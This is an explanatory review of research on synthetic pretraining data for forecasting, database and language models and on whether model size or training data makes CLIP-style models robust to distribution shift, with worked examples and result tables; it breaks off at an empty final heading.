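KernelSynth treats a time series as one draw from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. Its kernels set the covariance between the values at any two time steps. The version in *Mix, Don't Pick* (Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) works as follows:

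1. Pick between one and five kernels at random from a bank of 41, which includes smooth kernels, periodic kernels and white noise.
2. Combine them pair by pair, adding with probability 0.8 and multiplying with probability 0.2.
3. With probability 0.5, also pick a mean function, such as a straight line, a sine wave or a random walk.
4. Compute the covariance between every pair of time steps, draw a random series with those covariances, and add the mean function.

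The training series have 1,024 steps, but four are enough to work through by hand. Suppose the program picks a periodic kernel with a period of two steps and white noise with a variance of 0.25, and adds them. The covariance between two steps that lie $d$ apart is

$$k(d) = e^{-2\sin^2(\pi d/2)} + 0.25\cdot\mathbb{1}[d=0]$$

This is 1.25 for a step with itself, 1 for steps two apart, which fall at the same point in the cycle, and $e^{-2}$, about 0.14, for steps one or three apart. The program puts these numbers in a matrix $K$ and finds a triangular matrix $L$ whose product with its own transpose gives back $K$:

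$$K = \begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.14&1&0.14\\0.14&1.25&0.14&1\\1&0.14&1.25&0.14\\0.14&1&0.14&1.25\end{pmatrix},\quad L \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.12&0&0&0\\0.12&1.11&0&0\\0.89&0.02&0.67&0\\0.12&0.89&0.01&0.67\end{pmatrix}$$

It then draws four independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, say 1.0, −1.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and multiplies them by $L$. The third value of the series is 0.89 × 1.0 + 0.02 × (−1.2) + 0.67 × 0.3, or 1.07. The whole series is 1.12, −1.21, 1.07, −0.61, a zigzag with some noise. If the program also picked a line that rises by 0.5 per step, adding it would give 1.12, −0.71, 2.07, 0.89.

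Multiplying kernels has a different effect from adding them. If the program had multiplied the periodic kernel by a smooth one that fades with distance, cycles far apart would resemble each other less, and the shape of the cycle would slowly change.

### Mixtures, simulated processes and rewritten text

Mixing real series is simpler. A program puts several series on a common scale, draws random positive weights that add up to 1, and sums the weighted series. For example, if a traffic series is 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and a rainfall series is 0.6, 0.0, 0.9, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the mixture 0.30, 0.60, 0.53. The mixture keeps the traffic peak and some of the rainfall's irregularity. *TempoPFN* (Moroshan, Siems et al., 2025) mixes two to ten series at a time, although all of its source series are synthetic.

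Their model, TempoPFN, trains on ten generators that imitate particular behaviours. Some produce step functions, sawtooth waves or sharp spikes on a flat baseline, and others borrow methods from audio synthesis. The most important one simulates a process that returns to a mean:

$$dy_t = \theta(\mu - y_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean, $\theta$ is the speed at which the series returns to it, and $\sigma$ is the size of the random shocks $dW_t$. With a mean of 10 and a speed of 0.3, a series at 20 falls by about 3 in the next step, plus or minus a shock. A hidden state switches at random between two regimes with different settings. When the mean jumps from 10 to 40, the series has a changepoint. Within a regime, the settings also drift along lines, waves or S-shaped curves, which creates trends. The program then distorts many of the series, for example by adding weekend dips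 or clipping high values.

Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, build on SARIMA, a classical model that computes each value from earlier values, values one season back and random shocks. Coefficients picked at random often make such a series explode. The team, mostly at Amazon, therefore picks the model's poles instead, which determine how fast a shock dies out. A pole of 0.9 leaves 90 per cent of the shock after one step, while a pole of 1.1 would make it grow by 10 per cent a step. The program picks poles smaller than 1 and multiplies them out. With poles of 0.9 and 0.5, and $L$ now standing for a shift back by one step,

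$$(1-0.9L)(1-0.5L) = 1 - 1.4L + 0.45L^2$$

which gives the stable rule $y_t = 1.4y_{t-1} - 0.45y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is the shock. The simulator, called SarSim0, then combines a fast series with a slow one, so that the height of a daily cycle can follow a weekly one, and adds noise that grows with the level of the series. It is fast enough to produce about a billion distinct series during training. KernelSynth was so slow that the team stopped at 10 million.

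For text, the generator is a language model that rewrites real documents, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) uses two such operations. Rephrasing changes the wording and removes clutter left over from copying web pages. Reformatting changes the form. For example, it turned a sentence about how the US military developed the Delphi method into a question and answer about the method's origin.

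### Eleven generators and two architectures

To test how much the choice of generator matters, Nagpal and colleagues trained two small forecasting models from scratch on data from each of 11 generators. Moirai-Small has 13.8 million parameters and processes a series in patches. Chronos-T5-Mini has 20 million parameters and converts values into a fixed set of symbols, then predicts the next symbol as a language model would. Each corpus contained 1 million windows of 1,024 values, and each run lasted 50,000 steps. The table gives normalised CRPS on GIFT-Eval for some of the corpora.

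| Pretraining data | Moirai-Small | Chronos-T5-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSynth | 0.734 | 0.936 |
| Exponential smoothing (level, trend and season change gradually) | 0.820 | 1.976 |
| Mean-reverting process with regimes | 0.910 | 0.981 |
| Chaotic systems | 1.154 | 1.842 |
| Sine waves and autoregressive signals | 1.194 | 1.153 |
| Equal mixture of all 11 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Real series | 0.814 | 0.791 |

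Moirai-Small had 1.6 times as much error when trained on data from the worst generator as on data from the best, and Chronos-T5-Mini had 2.1 times as much. The ranking of generators also depended on the architecture. Exponential smoothing was the second-best generator for Moirai-Small and the worst for Chronos-T5-Mini. After training on it, Chronos-T5-Mini made nearly twice the error of the seasonal-naive forecast. Each result comes from a single run, but the reversal is too large to be noise. The experiment doesn't show which feature of the architectures causes it.

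The equal mixture is a safe choice. It ties with KernelSynth for Moirai-Small. For Chronos-T5-Mini, it clearly beats KernelSynth on MASE, but its advantage on CRPS is uncertain (the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.2 per cent worse to 8.2 per cent better). A developer who used the mixture would do about as well as one who had tested every generator first.

The team then blended the mixture with real series in different proportions, keeping the total at 1 million windows. These scores are averages over three runs, so the real-only rows differ slightly from those in the previous table.

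| Real share of windows | Moirai-Small CRPS | Moirai-Small MASE | Chronos-T5-Mini CRPS | Chronos-T5-Mini MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 1.172 | 0.779 | 1.052 |
| 75% | 0.685 | 0.984 | 0.794 | 1.052 |
| 50% | 0.710 | 1.012 | 0.772 | 1.019 |
| 25% | 0.775 | 1.100 | 0.780 | 1.044 |
| 0% | 0.733 | 1.058 | 0.899 | 1.165 |

Replacing a quarter of the real windows with synthetic ones cut Moirai-Small's CRPS by 17.5 per cent. Chronos-T5-Mini gained almost nothing. Its best mix, half real and half synthetic, was 1 per cent better than real data alone on CRPS, well within the uncertainty, and 3 per cent better on MASE. However, it forecast as well with three quarters of the real windows replaced as it did with all of them.

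Moirai-Small's performance did not change smoothly with the share of real data. It was worse with a quarter real data than with none, by about three times the typical variation between runs. The three runs used the same corpus and differed only in the model's random starting point and the randomness of training, so an unlucky sample of real series could explain the drop. I would not read the 75 per cent figure as a precise optimum. The paper doesn't either, and it recommends testing the mix for each family of models.

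### Whether synthetic data is enough

Two teams report that a model pretrained without any real data can forecast well. TempoPFN, with about 40 million parameters, has a CRPS of 0.533 on GIFT-Eval, ahead of TimesFM 2.0 at 0.550 and Chronos-Bolt at 0.574, both trained on real series. Moroshan and colleagues credit the synthetic data generators rather than the network. In a shorter training run on the same synthetic corpus, a 28-million-parameter Transformer scored 0.581, against 0.577 for their own architecture. Removing one generator at a time raised the error by 2 to 26 per cent, with the largest increase from removing the mean-reverting process.

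Oreshkin and colleagues trained several existing architectures on SarSim0 alone. The best, PatchTST, scored 0.573 on GIFT-Eval, where lower is better. Their version of Chronos-Small scored 0.608, compared with 0.662 for the published version. Their models also beat AutoARIMA, which scored 0.912, even though AutoARIMA fits a SARIMA model to each test series and SARIMA produced their training data. On the M-Series, a collection of mostly short and regular business and economic series, AutoARIMA was slightly better on MASE.

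These comparisons are with other developers' released models, which differ in more than their data and are no longer the strongest. In the July 2026 result files, Chronos-2 scored 0.485, about 9 per cent better than TempoPFN. On fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks, TempoPFN ranked fifth, behind four models whose pretraining included real data. It did well on series with bursts and spikes, which its generators imitate, and badly on series with several overlapping cycles. On long forecasts of electricity use recorded every 15 minutes, its CRPS was 1.010, compared with 0.656 for TiRex, which was trained partly on real data.

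Synthetic data alone did worse in a different field, relational databases. These are sets of linked tables, such as a shop's customers, products and purchases. Companies seldom publish them, so Kothapalli, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *PLUREL*, generate them in three stages:

1. Draw a random network of tables, which determines which tables refer to which others.
2. Link individual rows, for example each purchase to a customer and a product. The program groups rows into clusters so that some links are much likelier than others.
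3. Fill in the values from a random network of causes and effects, in which the value in one column depends on other columns and on the linked rows. Trends, cycles and noise enter at the starting points of the network.

The team trained a Transformer on 1,024 synthetic databases, on real ones only, or on the synthetic ones and then the real ones. They had six real databases, and held out one at a time for testing while training on the other five. The table gives averages over 10 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a customer will leave, and 8 that involve predicting a number. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation that it predicts.

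| Pretraining data | AUROC, yes-or-no tasks | $R^2$, numerical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 22.6% |
| Synthetic only | 68.5% | 15.2% |
| Synthetic, then real | 70.4% | 25.7% |

Synthetic data nearly matched real data on the yes-or-no tasks but fell far behind on the numerical ones. Training on both was best on average, though it did worse than real data alone on 4 of the 18 tasks. Kothapalli and colleagues suspect this is because their synthetic databases contain no text and no meaningful column names. In a real database, a column name like "price" gives information about the values in that column, and a model can't learn that connection from data without meaningful names.

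The next table compares the design of the studies. It includes Wen and colleagues' run on KernelSynth alone.

| Study | Synthetic data | Real data in the comparison | Same model trained on both? | Synthetic data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moroshan and colleagues | 10 million series, ten generators | Other developers' corpora | No | Better than older models, worse than the newest |
| Oreshkin and colleagues | About 1 billion series, one simulator | Other developers' corpora | No | Better than older models |
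| Nagpal and colleagues, Moirai-Small | 1 million windows, 11 generators | 1 million windows | Yes | Better |
| Nagpal and colleagues, Chronos-T5-Mini | 1 million windows, 11 generators | 1 million windows | Yes | Worse |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 million series, KernelSynth | 4.5 million series | Yes | Worse |
| Kothapalli and colleagues | 1,024 databases | Five databases | Yes | Worse |

In three of the four cases where a team trained the same model separately on synthetic and real data, synthetic data gave worse results. The exception was Moirai-Small, whose real corpus was weak because hourly energy records made up 56 per cent of it. The teams that reported success with synthetic data alone compared their models with other teams' models, and they used far more synthetic series or a wider range of generators than Wen and colleagues did. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because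 a large, varied synthetic corpus can beat a small or lopsided real one, or a good real one used to less effect in an older model. Nobody has shown that it beats a large, varied real corpus when the model is the same. Both teams that succeeded with synthetic data alone expect that adding real data would help.

### Rewritten text and the original

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of methods for rewriting language models' pretraining data. The team generated over a trillion tokens. In the standard experiment, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten text and half original web text of high educational quality. They scored the model by its average over 12 benchmarks, with three solved examples in the prompt.

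The instruction given to the generator mattered most. DCLM, the best of the existing web corpora, scored 13.77. Web pages rewritten as mathematics problems scored 15.31, as tables with a question 14.83, as lists of frequently asked questions 14.45, and as tutorials 14.30. Most older instructions, such as to condense a page or rewrite it in the style of Wikipedia, did no better than DCLM.

A larger generator helped only up to a point. With the mathematics instruction, the score rose from 13.80 for a generator with 270 million parameters to 15.31 for one with 1 billion, then fell slightly to 14.76 for one with 27 billion. Variety in the output seems to matter more. SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, made better training data than Qwen 3 at the same size, although only 68 per cent of its mathematics problems had complete solutions, compared with all of Qwen's. Qwen's problems were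 much less varied, and in a larger sample 7,619 of 10,000 began with the same word.

Original web text is still needed. The high-quality web text scored 11.82 by itself, and every mixture beat both of its ingredients:

| Format | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Frequent questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
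| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The original text mainly restored performance on tests of everyday language and common sense. On mathematics problems it added almost nothing, less than the variation between runs. In a finer search, the score peaked when 60 to 80 per cent of the tokens were synthetic, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two teams measured performance. Kang's team used loss on mostly human-written text, which puts rewritten text at a disadvantage, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which consist of questions.

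Yu and Xiong studied what happens when real text runs out. They limited real text to a tenth of the tokens that the Chinchilla law recommends for each model's size. One model trained on this text repeatedly until it stopped improving. Another used their method, SynPro. In each round of SynPro, the model trains on real and rewritten text until its loss on a reference set stops falling. The researchers then retrain the generator that rewrites the text, with rewards for good writing, faithfulness to the source document, and text that the model can still learn from. The generator rewrites the corpus again and training continues. For comparison, a third model trained on as many tokens as the SynPro model, but all of them were new real text. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on nine tasks.

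| Parameters | Real tokens available | Repetition | SynPro | New real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

Matching the SynPro model with a single pass through new real text would take 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as matching the repetition model. The method depended on the rewards used to train its generator. Without the faithfulness reward, the 400-million-parameter model closed only 39 per cent of the gap between repetition and new text, compared with 79 per cent for the full method. Before training, the generator often invented answers, and only 35 per cent of its reformatted documents were faithful to the source.

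### Four explanations for the benefit of mixing

If synthetic data helps by filling gaps in the real corpus, as Wen and colleagues suggested, it should help most where real data is scarce. We can check this roughly using Nagpal and colleagues' scores by subject. The table gives CRPS on short forecasts, with each model's best mix.

| Subject | Share of real windows | Moirai-Small, real only → 75% real | Chronos-T5-Mini, real only → 50% real |
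|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.1% | 0.79 → 0.55 | 0.85 → 0.61 |
| Sales | 1.0% | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
| Web and cloud operations | 6.5% | 0.79 → 0.56 | 0.58 → 0.60 |
| Transport | 17.9% | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| Energy | 57.6% | 0.95 → 0.80 | 0.91 → 0.81 |

Healthcare, the rarest subject, gained most in both models. Energy doesn't fit this pattern, because it gained a good deal despite supplying most of the real data. Better coverage could still explain its gain, since nearly all of the energy windows are hourly and the benchmark includes other sampling rates. The database experiments support the coverage explanation more directly. Training on more tokens made the model worse on real tasks when there were only 8 to 32 synthetic databases, but helped when there were many more. TempoPFN also did worse when the team removed a generator, which supports the same explanation.

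Coverage explains less about text. Faithful rewriting adds no facts, so all it can widen is the range of formats and wordings.

Synthetic data may also act as a regulariser, limiting overfitting to the real data. In that case even unrealistic data should help. Mohri and colleagues found that shuffled web pages improved a model trained repeatedly on a small sample, which fits this explanation. SynPro's results fit it less well, because a regulariser need not be faithful to the source. The database study also fits less well, because the model trained on the synthetic data first, so that data could not dilute the real data when the model might have overfitted it. It is unclear whether regularisation explains the results for Moirai-Small. Mixing real series with series from each of the 11 generators separately would help to answer this, because poor generators should help nearly as much as good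 ones if regularisation is the reason.

Synthetic text may also be denser, so that a model learns more from each token. Niklaus and colleagues provide the best evidence. They replaced half of the high-quality text with low-quality web pages rewritten as tutorials, and the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. However, some of the gain from rewriting comes from matching the form of the tests. With SmolLM2 as the generator, the table format raised the SQuAD score by 18.7 points over DCLM but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a continuation test, from 9.25 to 7.66. SynPro's models also did worse on HellaSwag than models trained on new real text at all three sizes, even where their average was higher.

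Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, try to make density measurable. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with limited compute can extract from data. They estimate it from the training curve:

$$S \approx \sum_{i}\left(\ell_i(x_i) - \ell_{\text{final}}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $\ell_i(x_i)$ is the model's loss on a piece of text when it first appears in training, and $\ell_{\text{final}}(x_i)$ is the finished model's loss on the same text. Random noise scores about zero because its loss never falls. Repetitive text scores low because its loss falls at once and then has no room to fall further. Text scores high when the model keeps learning from it.

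The team rewarded a generator for raising this quantity and trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on its output. They then replaced part of the synthetic text with real web text. Models trained on 25 or 50 per cent synthetic text scored higher on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, than models trained on only synthetic or only real text. The team regards these tasks as out-of-distribution, but they fine-tuned the models on each task first, so the scores are not zero-shot.

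The result weakly supports density. With synthetic text only, the trained generator raised the average GLUE score from 73.9 to 76.7, and an untrained copy of GPT-2 raised it to 76.0. The 0.7-point difference between them is close to the variation between runs. Training on synthetic text also made the learners worse at predicting ordinary web text. The real text in the mixtures was OpenWebText, which imitates GPT-2's original training data, so the learners had probably seen much of it or something very similar. The synthetic text may have helped partly because it was new to them.

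The remaining explanation is that synthetic data takes the place of repeated data. SynPro is the strongest evidence for this, since it recovered most or all of what was lost to repetition. But this doesn't explain every gain. The DCLM run in Niklaus and colleagues' study used 21 billion tokens from a corpus of trillions, so it didn't need to repeat any data, yet mixtures with rewritten text still beat it. Nagpal and colleagues kept every corpus at 1 million windows, so a model went through its data equally often whatever the mix. Moirai-Small's gain must therefore come from coverage or regularisation, not from less repetition.

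The explanations also imply different results for larger models. If synthetic data replaces repeated data, it should help more as models grow and need more tokens than a fixed real corpus can supply. If it helps because it is denser, small models, which have little capacity, should gain most. So far the gain from rewritten text has hardly changed with size. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests at four model sizes, it stayed between 4.7 and 5.2 points. SynPro improved on repetition by 7.5 per cent at 400 million parameters, 7.9 per cent at 1.1 billion and 7.6 per cent at 2 billion. However, in the SynPro tests Yu and Xiong gave larger models proportionally more real text, which kept the shortage the same at every size. With a fixed corpus, the shortage would grow with model size, and SynPro might then help larger models more.

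## Whether size or data makes models robust to new distributions

Larger models usually score higher on both familiar and unfamiliar data, but this may only mean that they are better at the task. A larger model is more robust to the change of distribution itself if it loses less accuracy than other models with the same score on the ordinary test. There is good evidence that size raises accuracy on shifted data, but little that it reduces the loss of accuracy caused by the shift.

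Most of this evidence comes from image classification. The standard test there is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers have built several shifted versions of it:

- ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs, collected by repeating the original procedure.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.
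- ObjectNet shows everyday objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a standard classifier got wrong.

### Effective robustness

Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two claims in 2020. They defined a model's effective robustness as its accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy that its standard score predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f))$$

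The baseline $\beta$ comes from a group of ordinary models, for example classifiers with different architectures trained on ImageNet. Researchers plot each model's shifted accuracy against its standard accuracy. The points form a curve, but they lie close to a straight line after both accuracies pass through the logit function, $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. Linear regression gives the slope $w$ and intercept $b$ of that line, and the inverse function, expit, turns the result back into an accuracy:

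$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}(w\,\text{logit}(x) + b)$$

In an invented example, the regression gives $w = 1$ and $b = -0.6$. A model with a standard accuracy of 80 per cent has a logit of 1.39. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.79, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 68.7 per cent.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Measured shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
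| Small | 70% | 56.2% | 56.5% | +0.3 |
| Large, same data | 80% | 68.7% | 68.5% | −0.2 |
| Small, other data | 70% | 56.2% | 64.0% | +7.8 |

The large model gains 12 points on the shifted test, and its drop from the standard test shrinks from 13.5 to 11.5 points. The baseline predicts nearly all of this improvement, so the model's effective robustness is about zero, even though the smaller drop makes it look more robust. The small model trained on other data has much higher effective robustness. The large model is still the better choice for a user who only wants the most accurate classifier.

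Real models mostly behave like the first two rows. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that in earlier evaluations of several hundred models, changing the architecture, the training algorithm or the number of training images usually left effective robustness unchanged. OpenAI's CLIP was an exception. It lost only 6 points on ImageNet-V2, while most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12.

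### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in many ways, so its robustness could have had several causes. OpenAI had already tested architecture and model size and found that neither affected robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five other possible causes.

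| Candidate | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Earlier studies trained on random subsets | Accuracy changed, effective robustness did not |
| Captions during training | CLIP and an ordinary classifier on the same images | Same trend line |
| Prompts at test time | Over a hundred variations | No real gain |
| Contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together | Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet | Little or no gain |
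| Training distribution | Flickr photographs instead of ImageNet | Clear gain |

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions by recovering the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr. The text included the class name for 94 per cent of the images. They then trained the same image network once on images with captions, as CLIP does, and once on images with class labels. The two kinds of model had roughly the same effective robustness, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

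These models were weak, reaching at most 31.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet when trained on the natural captions, so the team also tried the reverse. They took YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP does become robust, and removed nearly all the language. They first trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. This model reached 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 per cent for CLIP.

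The prompt experiments showed that effective robustness can be misleading. Some prompts raised it, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing random guesses into a model's answers has the same effect, because a classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy when the distribution shifts.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from a more diverse training distribution. Their experiments support the role of the distribution better than the role of diversity, which they didn't measure. They compared only two sources, YFCC and ImageNet, which differ in many other ways. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) found exceptions to the influence of data. Accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch depended strongly on the training data, but accuracy on ImageNet-V2 depended more on architecture. On ImageNet-A, models trained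 with captions beat ordinary classifiers regardless of the training data.

### Objections to the measure

Effective robustness depends on which test counts as standard. ImageNet is the obvious choice when every model was trained on it, but the choice is much less clear for CLIP, which was trained on web images. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice can reverse the conclusion. With ImageNet as the standard test, models trained on YFCC looked more robust on ImageNet-V2 than models trained on ImageNet. With a standard test built from YFCC, the ImageNet models looked more robust. A model does relatively badly on a standard test that doesn't match its training data, so its score on the shifted test looks better than expected.

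Shi and colleagues therefore predicted shifted accuracy from two standard tests, one for each training source:

$$\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b)$$

They fitted this plane to models trained on either source or a mix of both. The table gives effective robustness in percentage points, averaged over four shifted ImageNet sets. LAION is a public collection of captioned images from web pages.

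| Models | One standard test (ImageNet) | Two standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| 13 trained on YFCC | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| 14 trained on LAION | +6.0 | 0.0 |

After the correction, CLIP's advantage nearly disappears. The advantage also shrinks from 22.6 points to 1.3 for LAION models that other teams trained and Shi and colleagues left out of the fit, although 7.5 points remain on ImageNet-R. The correction needs a test set that matches each model's training data, so outsiders cannot apply it to a model with a private corpus. It also assumes that the two standard tests resemble each other much more than either resembles the shifted test.

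Under this objection, the effect still comes from data rather than model size, but it should be described differently. A LAION model still classifies sketches better than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. Shi and colleagues argue that this reflects familiarity with other kinds of image rather than a general ability to handle new distributions.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports the familiarity explanation. It compares CLIP models trained only on natural photographs from LAION with models trained on equally large random samples of LAION, in which an estimated 8 to 14 per cent of images were renditions. The models trained only on photographs were much less accurate on renditions at every scale tried. Replacing 13 or 16 million of the photographs with renditions greatly improved accuracy on renditions and had little effect on accuracy on natural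 images. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are therefore hardly out-of-distribution tests for a model trained on a broad web crawl.

Robustness to one distribution shift may not carry over to another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested this with language models during fine-tuning. It removed the part of each shifted score that ordinary accuracy explains, then compared what was left across shifted tests. The same model could show a strong positive correlation between one pair of tests and a negative one between another pair. These models were fine-tuned, not zero-shot, but the result is a good reason to distrust a claim of robustness based on one or two shifted tests.

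### Mixing image sources

If the training distribution matters this much, a developer might want to combine the strengths of several sources. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on up to 15 million image-caption pairs from each of six sources: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (web images with their HTML descriptions), RedCaps (Reddit posts), Shutterstock (stock photos), and Wikipedia. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, while RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Carefully edited sources such as Wikipedia didn't reliably beat lightly filtered ones.

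Mixing data sources made models less robust than training on the best source alone. Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from each of YFCC and LAION fell on a line between the lines for the two separate sources. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same result, so the cause wasn't a shortage of data from each source. As the proportions changed in steps, the line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's. Averaging the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model also gave a result on the mixture's line, so a developer can estimate a mixture's robustness without training on it.

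In forecasting, by contrast, mixtures of real and synthetic series often beat either alone. Nobody seems to have tested why, but much of the conflict may come from the different metrics the studies used. Effective robustness excludes gains that come from higher standard accuracy, so a mixture could raise both standard and shifted accuracy and its robustness could still look diluted. The forecasting scores count any reduction in error.

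The forecasting benchmarks also average over many subjects, whereas Nguyen and colleagues compared each mixture with the best source for each shift. Suppose one corpus gives normalised errors of 0.6 on energy and 1.0 on sales, another gives 1.0 and 0.6, and their mixture gives 0.7 on both. The mixture is worse than the better corpus on each subject, but it wins the benchmark because its geometric mean error is 0.70, compared with 0.77 for either corpus alone. In Nagpal and colleagues' tests, the best mix for Chronos-T5-Mini was likewise better than real data on some subjects and slightly worse on others. Comparing the two fields properly would require fitting a baseline for forecasting models, with one standard and one shifted set of series, and seeing where the mixtures fall relative to it.

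### CLIP models of different sizes on different corpora

Robustness aside, larger CLIP models are more accurate, and the corpus affects how fast accuracy improves with training compute. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained CLIP models of five sizes on 80 million, 400 million or 2.3 billion LAION image-text pairs. They compared these with three of OpenAI's models, which had the same architectures but were trained on a private corpus of 400 million pairs. For each group they fitted a power law relating error to training compute. The table converts the fitted exponents into the reduction in error from ten times the compute.

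| Task | OpenAI's corpus | LAION |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification, ImageNet | 31% | 22% |
| Zero-shot classification, five shifted ImageNet sets | 42% | 26% |
| Image retrieval, MS-COCO | 11% | 17% |
| Image retrieval, Flickr30K | 21% | 35% |

Models trained on OpenAI's corpus improved faster at classification, while those trained on LAION improved faster at retrieval, which means finding the picture that matches a caption. Neither corpus is therefore better overall. Cherti and colleagues suspect that OpenAI chose images in a way that suited ImageNet. The makers of LAION kept pairs that an OpenAI model scored as matching well, which may favour retrieval. The experiment can't confirm either guess, and the trend lines for OpenAI's corpus are fitted to only three models.

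Two of the LAION models make it possible to compare the effect of changing the corpus with the effect of increasing model size. ViT-L/14 reached 75.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet when trained on OpenAI's corpus and 75.2 per cent when trained on LAION. Its retrieval scores on MS-COCO were 61.1 and 71.1 respectively. Moving from ViT-L/14 to the larger ViT-H/14 on LAION added 2.8 points on ImageNet and 2.3 on MS-COCO. Changing the corpus therefore made less difference than increasing model size on ImageNet, but over four times as much difference on MS-COCO. The corpora also differ in volume, so composition may not account for all of the 10-point gain in retrieval.

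Model size, data and training budget also limited the gains from one another. The two smallest architectures did no better with 2.3 billion pairs than with 400 million until the team raised the number of pairs processed in training to 34 billion. Longer training hardly improved ViT-L/14 with 400 million pairs, but it did with 2.3 billion. For models trained on LAION, accuracy on the shifted sets rose closely in line with accuracy on ImageNet, as the baseline in the invented example would predict for models that gain accuracy but no effective robustness.

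Later work mostly confirms that larger models score higher, with some exceptions. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that larger CLIP models beat smaller ones under every image perturbation it tested. On rotated images, one of the largest models scored 57.4 per cent and a small one 30.1, although the large model also used higher-resolution, 378-pixel images. Models trained on curated data relied less on image backgrounds, but larger models didn't necessarily do so.

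Enlarging CLIP's text network can lower its zero-shot performance. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) compared models with a medium-sized image network and text networks of different sizes. Over three training runs, average zero-shot performance was 38.4 per cent with the tiny text network and 37.6 per cent with the giant one, and the tiny network did better in every run. The team chose this pair for repeated runs because it showed the smallest drop in performance in their experiments.

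For classifiers trained directly on a task, adding parameters often does not improve performance under distribution shift. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found no benefit from larger models on Waterbirds, where birds appear against misleading backgrounds, or on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. On satellite images, only the first increase in size helped. These classifiers saw labelled examples of their task, so the results are weak evidence about zero-shot use of larger pretrained models.

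In some cases, neither size nor data was decisive. *CLIMP* (2026) replaced CLIP's Transformers with Mamba, a state-space network. On ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside ImageNet's classes, its models beat a standard CLIP trained on 167 times as many images. Averaged over five shifted sets, their lead over the best Transformer trained for comparison was much smaller, at 2.0 points. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also tested four CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data. Their failure rates on ImageNet-R were within about three points of one another, although the data mattered more for other kinds of altered image.

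### Rare concepts and new combinations

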